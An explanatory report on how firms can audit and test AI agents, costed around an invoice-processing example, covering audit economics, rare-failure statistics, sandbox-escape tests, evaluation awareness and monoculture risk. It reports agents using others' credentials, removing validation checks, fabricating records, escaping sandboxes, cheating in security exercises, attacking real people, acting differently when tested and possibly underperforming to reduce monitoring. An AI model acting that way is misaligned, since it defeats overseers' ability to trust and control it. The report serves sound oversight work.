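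Yang proposes choosing between the two methods on a trial batch with known answers. The firm switches to separate rankings only if they did at least as well as the single ranking in the trial, the score predicted errors better in some groups than in others, and the groups' error rates differed by at least three percentage points. With a 20% budget, this test kept most of the gains on programming and matched the single ranking on mathematics. Yang's models got between 25% and 64% of answers wrong, however, while the new invoice agent makes one error in 200 invoices. The trial would therefore be expensive for the invoice firm, which would have to check many invoices to find enough errors.

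The mathematical part of Yang's paper is more limited than the experiments. Yang proves an upper bound on how far the two methods can differ in the errors they find, assuming that all groups have the same error rate. A firm can't tell from this bound which method is better.

Reviewers can also cover more items with the same budget if they use a simple check to choose which ones get a thorough check. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes such a gate for records of what agents did. The gate cut requests to the auditing model from 1,215 to 347, mostly by skipping harmless runs. However, any unsafe run that the gate wrongly passes never reaches the auditing model. The model provider's safety filter also blocked 15 of the 347 requests, and 14 of the 15 affected runs were unsafe.

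### Random audits

Dishonest suppliers make targeting harder because they can adapt to it. If the firm checks only invoices above $5,000, a supplier can send a false one for $4,900, whereas a random audit could catch a false invoice of any amount.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as a gamble. Someone who gains $Y$ from an offence, and who faces a punishment worth $f$ with probability $p$, expects

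$$\mathbb{E}U = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

and goes ahead if this is better than the alternatives. For a person who cares only about the average outcome, and who would gain nothing by staying honest, the audit deters when $pf > Y$.

Suppose a supplier can gain $2,000 from a false invoice and loses $20,000 if the firm finds out, counting repayment, penalties and lost business. To deter false invoices, the chance of detection must exceed 10%. If the firm's check catches 70% of false invoices, it has to audit just over 14% of invoices, which costs about $11,400 a month. Doubling the supplier's $20,000 loss would halve that cost.

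A risk-neutral offender cares only about $pf$, the probability of being caught times the penalty, so Becker notes that an enforcer could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing those few severely. But experienced judges believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in Becker's framework means that offenders like risk. If they do, rare and harsh penalties deter less than frequent and mild ones with the same average. The size of a penalty is also limited, since a firm can't take more from a supplier than the supplier has.

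Audits can be random even when they respond to what someone reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies a contract in which one party sees the outcome for free and the other must pay to verify it. If verification follows a fixed rule rather than chance, the best contract resembles debt. The borrower pays a set amount, and the lender investigates only when the borrower reports a result too low to cover it.

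Townsend then shows, with a two-outcome example, that a random rule can do better. If the lender always investigates a report of a poor result, a borrower with a good result would lose more by lying than is needed to deter the lie. The lender can therefore investigate slightly less often, save some of the cost and still get honest reports. In related models of taxation, the tax authority also rewards taxpayers who are found honest in a random audit.

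The invoice firm could combine these ideas by checking all of its riskiest invoices and a random share of the rest. The random checks mostly wouldn't catch enough of the agent's errors to cover their cost, so their value would depend on how well they deter suppliers from cheating and how much the firm learns from them about its agent.

### When there are too few audits

With too small a budget, random audits can stop deterring anyone. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out the threshold. Their agents are people or firms who make claims, such as applicants for benefits. Each of $n$ claimants can claim one of several payments, and the auditor can afford $B$ audits. If

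$$B \leq n \times \frac{\text{highest payment} - \text{next highest payment}}{\text{penalty for falsely claiming the highest}}$$

then it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the highest payment, whatever audit rule the auditor chooses. In other words, if all the others do it, nobody gains by being honest.

For example, suppose 1,000 contractors each bill $300 for an urgent job or $200 for a standard one, and a false claim of urgency costs the contractor $1,000 if the auditor finds it. The threshold for deterring false claims is 100 audits. With 90 audits and everybody claiming urgency, each claim has a 9% chance of being audited. A false claim is then worth $300 – $90 = $210 on average, more than the $200 from billing honestly.

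But if only the 500 contractors with urgent jobs claim urgency, the same 90 audits cover 18% of claims, and a false claim is worth $120. So with 90 audits, either honesty or mass fraud can be an equilibrium. Das and colleagues plan for the worse outcome. With 101 audits, a false claim is worth at most $199 even if every contractor claims urgency, and mass fraud is no longer an equilibrium.

Higher penalties substitute for audits. A $2,000 penalty would reduce the threshold in the example to 50. Das and colleagues prove these results and use simulations only to illustrate them. Their proofs assume that an audit always detects a false claim. If audits missed 30% of false claims, the threshold at the example's original penalty would be about 143.

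Another option is to change what people can gain from a claim. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who can audit only some of the people sharing a good. The best rule keeps people honest by combining targeted random audits with allocations that deliberately differ from the principal's ideal. The invoice firm could similarly cap what it pays a new supplier without a check.

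### Whether audits deter an AI agent

Penalties can deter suppliers and vendors, but an AI agent may not respond to them. However, there is some evidence that audits can change an agent's behaviour during training.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model was audited and penalized during training, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones at the same expected penalty. The model's win rate, as scored by a judge, rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability. The paper attributes this mainly to deterrence and, to a lesser extent, to the extra information that audits add to training. Becker's risk-neutral offender would have treated these audit rules as equivalent. The model's response may differ because training can respond only to penalties that occur, and very rare ones may hardly appear.

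In that experiment, random audits were about as effective per audit as targeted ones. Under targeted audits, slightly more outputs than expected (3.7%) landed just below the score that triggered an audit, as with the supplier's $4,900 invoice. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1% to 7.5%. Random audits had no threshold to avoid. As the model changed, the targeting rule also exceeded its budget, selecting 8.2% of outputs for audit instead of the planned 5%.

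Audits can also improve training by correcting the training signal. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model learned to replace a string of digits while an automatic checker checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. Auditing as few as a quarter of the accepted answers and correcting the signal to match raised accuracy and reduced copying.

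Most organisations that deploy agents don't train them, but they can tell an agent that somebody may audit it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models chose among several reports on the factors behind an answer. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly picked the one with the highest payoff, whether or not it was truthful. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. So the models could follow an incentive when given the payoffs, but were much worse at working it out themselves, which a deployed agent would usually have to do.

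The same work shows why an agent's own report shouldn't determine whether it is audited. If disclosing more makes an audit more likely, the agent can benefit from withholding information. In a synthetic test with 600 cases, setting a minimum 10% chance of an audit regardless of the report made truthful reporting the best choice in 98.4% of them.

On this evidence, a deployer should value audits of an agent mainly for the errors they find, and treat any deterrence as an extra benefit. Auditing a random 5% of the new agent's invoices costs $4,000 a month and prevents about $3,500 of losses. The audits reduce losses on the other 95% only if the firm uses the results to change the agent's instructions, reduce its scope or replace it.

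### How much review a quality target needs

If audits don't change an agent's behaviour, the quality of its delivered work depends on how good the agent is and how many of its errors reviewers catch. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, turns this into a minimum amount of review. Let $\sigma$ be the share of outputs that are right before review, $c$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and $K/N$ the share of outputs that reviewers see. With reviews spread evenly, the share that is right afterwards is

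$$\sigma + (1-\sigma)\,c\,\frac{K}{N}$$

To reach a target of $p_{\min}$, the organisation therefore needs

$$\frac{K}{N} \geq \frac{p_{\min} - \sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}$$

In Azevedo's worked case, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the target is for 80% of final outputs to be correct. The formula gives 0.25 / 0.2925, so reviewers must check about 85% of outputs. Even if they checked every output, no more than 84% would be correct. For a higher target, Azevedo advises against delegating the work under the current design and suggests finding a better agent, improving the review or dividing the task into easier parts. If the agent were right 65% of the time, reviewers would need to check only 66% of outputs to meet the 80% target.

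Meeting the threshold can take just as much review when the agent is very reliable. The new invoice agent makes 99.5% of payments correctly. To raise that to 99.8%, the firm would have to check 86% of its invoices, and it couldn't reach 99.9% even by checking them all.

The 85% threshold is binding only if reviewers can't tell which outputs are risky, though Azevedo describes it as binding however the organisation allocates the work. The threshold is the share of *errors* that reviewers must see. In the worked case, 45% of outputs contain errors, so a perfect ranking would let reviewers meet the target by checking about 38% of outputs. The invoice firm's ranking puts 80% of errors in a fifth of the invoices, so the firm could get close to its 99.8% target by checking far fewer than 86% of them.

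Azevedo also derives how much work to give an agent on each kind of task. Up to a ceiling, the amount is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is the agent's success rate, and it peaks at a success rate of 75%. The formula sensibly gives less work to a weak agent, but it also reduces the agent's work towards zero as its success rate approaches 100%, because Azevedo's measure of oversight burden grows without limit there. Azevedo's explanation is that review rarely finds errors in very good work, which is a reason to review such work less but a poor reason to delegate less of it.

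### How review can hide a weak agent

When reviewers fix an agent's errors, the final results look better than the agent's own work. Azevedo calls this *masking* and measures it by dividing the success rate after correction by the success rate before it. In a second worked example, the agent's recorded success rate is 66.7% and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The corrected rate is 90%, so the agent looks 35% more competent than it would without correction.

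Part of that 35% exaggeration comes from how Azevedo keeps the record. The agent's true success rate in this example is 80%, but the recorded rate is lower because Azevedo cautiously lets the estimate drift towards zero as old evidence loses weight. At the true rate, the corrected results would be 94% right and the exaggeration would be about 18%.

A manager who sees good results may mistakenly cut the review that produced them. In Azevedo's simulations, a rule that relied on corrected results alone gave agents 36% too much authority. For very reliable agents, comparing error rates is more informative than Azevedo's ratio. If the invoice firm checks everything, its delivered success rate rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%, but stopping the checks would more than triple its delivered error rate, from 0.15% to 0.5%.

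Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction. A firm that reviews only its riskiest invoices would still overestimate its overall error rate, because those invoices have far more errors than the rest. A random sample avoids this bias, which is another reason to keep some random audits even when a targeted check finds more errors for the money.

The capacity threshold and the masking ratio follow by algebra from Azevedo's assumptions that each output is either right or wrong, reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, and the agent doesn't adapt to the reviewers. Azevedo also proves a theorem about the limit on reliable performance for a system with recorded reviews that happen at random at a fixed rate. A formula for how long an agent can run before people must intervene is an approximation that overestimated the times in simulation by about 20%. The simulations use the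 same assumptions as the theory, so they test whether the formulas are consistent, not whether real review works this way. Azevedo didn't study the method in production or compare it with strong alternatives.

### Choosing a reviewer

Azevedo's formula also assumes that review never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, found that reviewers can make this error often enough to make review harmful. They had two models review answers by a third, Haiku-5-5, to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Both reviewers scored 803 when they answered the questions on their own.

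| Procedure | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | – | – | 786 |
| Haiku-4-5 reviews it | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini reviews it | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 fixed slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but it made so many right answers wrong that the firm would have done better without a review. The firm could not have learned this from Haiku-4-5's own score or its catch rate. An organisation has to compare the final answers each procedure produces, including those it would get with no review.

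Bui and Mai compared two ways of choosing a review procedure, with each of four models in turn writing the draft. When they chose a procedure by its final answers, accuracy on new questions averaged 79.7%, against 76.8% when they chose the reviewer with the best solo score. In a second study, in which a small model checked numerical reports, both methods scored only 32.8%.

Comparing procedures requires verified answers, which can be expensive, but usually not for every question. If two procedures give the same answer to a question, that question can't affect which of them is better. Bui and Mai's audit obtains verified answers one at a time and stops once no other procedure could beat the chosen one by more than a set number of right answers. They prove that this limit holds for that batch whatever the remaining verified answers turn out to be, but the guarantee doesn't cover new questions.

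With 700 questions and a permitted shortfall of seven, random selection required opening 599 answers on average. Selecting only from questions on which the procedures disagreed cut this to 250, and picking the most useful disagreements cut it to 223. Most of the saving therefore came from skipping questions on which the procedures agreed. Any firm that already has every procedure's answers can do this without special software.

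The saving is even larger if the second opinion is cheap. Suppose a review costs $1, a verified answer costs $4, and the reviewer agrees with the draft three times out of four. For a single item, a firm that buys the review first needs the verified answer only when the reviewer disagrees with the draft, so it spends $2 on average instead of $4. This doesn't always work as well over a whole batch. Bui and Mai construct cases in which one well-chosen purchase would be enough, but a firm that doesn't know which purchase that is must expect to make about half as many purchases as there are open items.

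A comparison of procedures also doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Bui and Mai compared two procedures on 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. One kept the figure quoted in the report, and the other copied the latest calculation. The two disagreed on five reports and were both wrong on all five, which was enough to prove that they were equally accurate. When Bui and Mai recomputed the other 43, they found that both procedures had given the same wrong figure on 35, so each was right on only eight of the 48 reports.

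## What tests before deployment can establish

The invoice firm believes its new agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong. If the true rate is above 0.975%, the unchecked agent costs more than the clerk. The firm can test its belief by running the agent on past invoices for which the firm knows the correct payments, and counting the mistakes.

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on $n$ invoices. If its error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the firm can rule out any error rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which

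$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, about 310 invoices processed without an error are enough to rule out the break-even error rate of 0.975% with 95% confidence, since 3 / 0.00975 is about 308. An agent with exactly that error rate would pass such a trial only one time in 20. The probability that an agent is good enough also depends on what the firm had reason to believe beforehand, so passing the trial doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

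A good agent can easily fail this trial. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 21% chance of processing 310 invoices without a mistake. A longer trial can allow for some mistakes. The firm could accept one mistake in a trial of about 490 invoices, or two in a trial of about 650. With 2,000 invoices it could accept up to 12, and an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about four times in five. But the firm has to fix the length in advance, because if it keeps extending the trial until the result looks good, it will approve bad agents more than 5% of the time.

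These numbers also hold only if the firm knows the right answer for every invoice. If it relies on its usual $8 check, which misses 30% of errors, it needs about 440 clean invoices instead of 310.

Large differences are much easier to detect. In the earlier example, the agent got either 0.3% or 2.3% of invoices wrong, so 310 invoices would contain about one error in the good case and seven in the bad one. Even a small trial would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, and knowing which one was true was worth almost $30,000 a month.

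### Failures too rare to test for

Some roles need far lower failure rates. If one wrong action costs $20 million, a failure rate of one in ten million still costs $2 per action on average. Ruling out that rate takes 30 million trials without a failure, which would take 250 years at 10,000 invoices a month. A computer could run the trials faster, but somebody would have to supply 30 million realistic cases and know the right answer to each.

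Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this limit decades ago. A flight-critical part of a commercial aircraft should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion flights without a failure, or more than three million years of flying for a single system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods can't feasibly establish reliability at this level.

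Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how software improves as engineers fix its faults, still need far too much testing. The other method runs several separately written versions of a program and assumes they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify this assumption at such low failure rates. The assumption is also doubtful for AI agents, since copies of one model can share failures.

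The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged the same limit in 1993, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

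Software can fill critical roles, but a clean test record alone can't establish that its failure rate is very low. Confidence in the deployment has to come from something else, such as a simple design that engineers can analyse or limits on the damage a failure can do. Engineers can't yet analyse a large language model the way they can a short control program, so deployers of AI agents depend more on limiting the damage.

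### What volume does

An agent with a low failure rate can still fail often if it acts often enough. Over $N$ independent actions, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

The table compares a test of 1,000 trials with a deployment of a million actions.

| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in the test | Chance of a failure in deployment | Expected failures in deployment |
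|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1 |

In the second row, the test almost always comes back clean and the deployment almost always fails somewhere.

A clean test record is weak evidence about any period much longer than the record. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the evaluator should put the chance that the next $n$ are also clean at $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about half. The chance that the next $10n$ are all clean is about 9%. An evaluator with good reasons to expect a reliable agent could be more optimistic, but the extra optimism would come from those reasons, not from the test.

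Some failures in real agents are too rare for a small test to detect reliably. In an assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reported one type of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At that rate, a test of 1,000 trials would have less than a 10% chance of showing the behaviour even once, while a million completions could contain up to 100 cases.

Developers can look for rare failures in very large sets of records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems during misconfigured security tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful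 failure rate, because many of the transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity to fail. A customer with a few thousand trial runs can't search at nearly that scale.

### Forecasting rare failures

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might still comply with it one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

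They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, $p$, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. They get it either from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words, or by running the query many times. They then convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then

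$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the predicted score rises with $n$. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query out of 100 has a one in a million (1 in 10⁶) chance of causing a failure, and the worst out of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴) chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 should cause a failure about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60, although no query in the test came near that last rate.

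Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low, because they make a deployment look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

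Total risk can also be high when no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

In a second set of experiments, closer to agents' work, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where the test had contained no likely bad choice, which is when a deployer needs a forecast, the advantage was small, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18. Choosing an answer from a list is also quite different from acting with tools.

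A forecast that may be off by up to a factor of ten is still useful if it is far below the acceptable rate, but not if it is close to it. The method also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, gives no margin of error, and assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. A firm could apply the idea by having the agent process each test invoice many times to find the ones it occasionally gets wrong. This is expensive, because an invoice that the agent gets wrong one time in 10,000 will probably show no errors in 100 runs.

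Developers also search for rare failures directly. OpenAI, for example, gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for bad behaviour in its models. Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says that the auditing agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. But the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина notes in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often such behaviour happens in real work. A firm may therefore have reason to reject an agent after such an audit, but it can't get the error rate for its cost calculation this way.

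### How consistent agents are

Most published agent tests report the share of tasks an agent completed in one run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench.

One measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed it, and averages the scores over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task completed every time scores 1, one completed four times scores 0.36, and one completed three times scores 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

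Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The study included models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not the stronger models released later in 2026.

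The rule of three still holds when the agent is inconsistent, as long as each trial uses a new invoice from the normal mix. The firm then gets a bound on the average error rate, whether the errors come from difficult invoices or from chance. But it can't save money by running 62 invoices five times each and counting 310 trials. If the agent always does the same thing with the same invoice, those runs count as only 62 trials, and the bound is nearly 5%.

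Rabanser and colleagues found that most models performed well despite faults such as tool timeouts, but many did worse when given the same instructions in different words. A firm that rewords its agent's instructions after a trial should therefore repeat at least part of the trial.

Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success. They were also better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. That is a problem for a firm that plans to review only the items its agent marks as doubtful.

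The most recent models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which is similar to the mistake the invoice firm fears. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. A language model judged the violations. Each benchmark used only one agent design, so the results may not apply to an agent with different tools.

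Errors in the test can distort such results. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that agents looked much more overconfident on the full set, partly because it marked correct answers as wrong.

### When the work differs from the test

The rule of three bounds the error rate only for cases like those in the trial. The firm's riskiest 20% of invoices have an error rate of 2%, and the rest have a rate of 0.125%, which averages to 0.5%. If the firm takes on many new suppliers and the risky share rises to 40%, the average rises to 0.875%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If the risky share reaches 50%, the average passes 1%, and the clerk becomes cheaper than the unchecked agent.

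The firm can prepare for this by measuring the error rate separately for each type of invoice and recalculating the average when the mix changes. That doesn't help with types of invoice missing from the trial, or with a fraudster who keeps trying new planted instructions until one works.

Anthropic's sandbox tests show how much a measured rate can depend on the test. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In November 2026 the company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

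| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

With 1,800 scenarios, chance could move the figure for Mythos 5.2 by about 0.8 percentage points either way. The gap between it and Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the improvement over the two earlier Mythos models is far too large to be due to chance.

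Another Anthropic test from the same month gave much higher rates. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside them. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this rate by up to 96%.

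Changing the test therefore changed the result by many times the sampling error. Both tests deliberately tempted the model, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. The figures are more useful for comparing models and safeguards than for predicting how often an agent will escape a particular firm's sandbox.

An agent can also pass a test by a route that won't exist in real work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in security exercises where models had to find hidden strings by an approved route. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models broke the rules in some of their 475 runs, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the exercise. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed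 some cases. In the invoice trial, an agent with access to the old accounts could get a perfect score by copying each payment from the ledger, so the firm should remove those records first.

### When the model notices the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI examined it in pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, as part of its work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation.

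A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audit used tools that read a model's internal states, and scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company says little about how the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. Without that information, a deployer knows that the test results are suspect but not whether they make the model look better or worse than it is.

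The worst case for the invoice firm is an agent that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If the agent suspected a test on 96% of the invoices, only about 12 of the 310 clean ones would be informative, and the firm couldn't rule out an error rate of 20%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and an invoice trial may look less like a test than AISI's did. If it does behave this way, though, a larger trial of the same kind would be a poor remedy, because most of the extra invoices would be uninformative too.

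Tests can also make agents look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 23% of real ones.

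A model's belief about the purpose of the test affected its success more than whether it noticed that it was being tested. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because it thought the warning was a trick. To check whether these beliefs caused the difference, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Saying only that the run was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

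This is good evidence that a test can misjudge an agent in either direction. The evidence is less reassuring about deliberate deception, because a model that wanted to look safe would have to guess the test's purpose correctly, and models that did so performed better. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model could underperform on a test to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

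Models also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

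More realistic tests should reduce both errors, but realistic simulations are hard to build. OpenAI found that models can detect a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies, according to Infobae. Realistic testing is easier for the invoice firm because, before any staged release, it can run the agent on live invoices with the real supplier records while the clerk continues to make the payments.

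At 10,000 invoices a month, a trial of 2,000 would take about six days. The clerk gets 0.4% of invoices wrong and the agent perhaps 0.5%, so the firm would have to investigate about 18 disagreements to find out who was right. It would miss any invoices on which both made the same mistake.

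## How running many copies changes the risk

A trial like this gets cheaper per invoice when many firms use the same agent. Suppose a thorough trial, with planted instructions and unusual invoices, costs $30,000. If one firm pays, that adds $3 to the cost of each invoice in the first month. If 100 firms of the same size run copies of the agent and split the bill, it adds three cents.

The firms can also pool their records. A firm with 310 clean invoices can rule out an error rate above about 1%. Together, 100 such firms can rule out a rate above about 0.01%, provided they all run the same version of the agent on similar invoices with similar instructions. When one firm finds a fault, the vendor can correct it in every copy, whereas correcting one human clerk doesn't correct the others.

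Copying an agent also copies its faults. If the vendor releases an update that makes the agent misread account numbers, all 100 firms could get it on the same night, and their agents could send thousands of wrong payments before anyone arrives at work. This dependence of many decisions on one model, or on models with the same weaknesses, is usually called *monoculture*. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" as one of six main ways an organisation's agents can fail together. It happens when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

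### The same average with a much worse month

Suppose each of $n$ copies handles one task and fails with probability $p$. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so that each copy's result has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If the results of any two copies have correlation $r$, their covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances:

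$$n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = n\,p(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)\,r\big)$$

The correlation doesn't affect the average number of failures, which is always $np$. For the invoice firm, $n$ is 10,000 payments a month and $p$ is 0.5%.

| Correlation between payments | Average wrong payments a month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 71 |
| 1 | 50 | 705 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two payments would be hard to notice, but it makes the monthly total ten times as variable because 10,000 payments form about 50 million pairs.

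The last row describes an agent with a shared fault that makes every payment wrong in one month out of 200. It makes no mistakes in the other 199 months. It averages 50 wrong payments a month, the same as the agent with independent errors, but the firm loses $20 million in the bad month.

The expected loss is $100,000 a month for both agents, so the firm can't distinguish them with its cost formula. The more dangerous agent could even look safer in the firm's records. The agent with independent errors makes about 600 wrong payments a year. The agent with the shared fault has a 94% chance of making none in a year and a 74% chance of making none in five years.

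A longer trial wouldn't help much, because this agent passes any trial that takes place in an ordinary month. Pooling records across firms doesn't solve the problem either, because 100 firms running copies in the same month process 100 times as many invoices but still observe only one month. By the rule of three, they would need about 600 clean months, or 50 years, to rule out a fault that occurs in one month in 200. Pooled records are therefore good evidence about errors that depend on the individual invoice but poor evidence about events that affect every copy at once.

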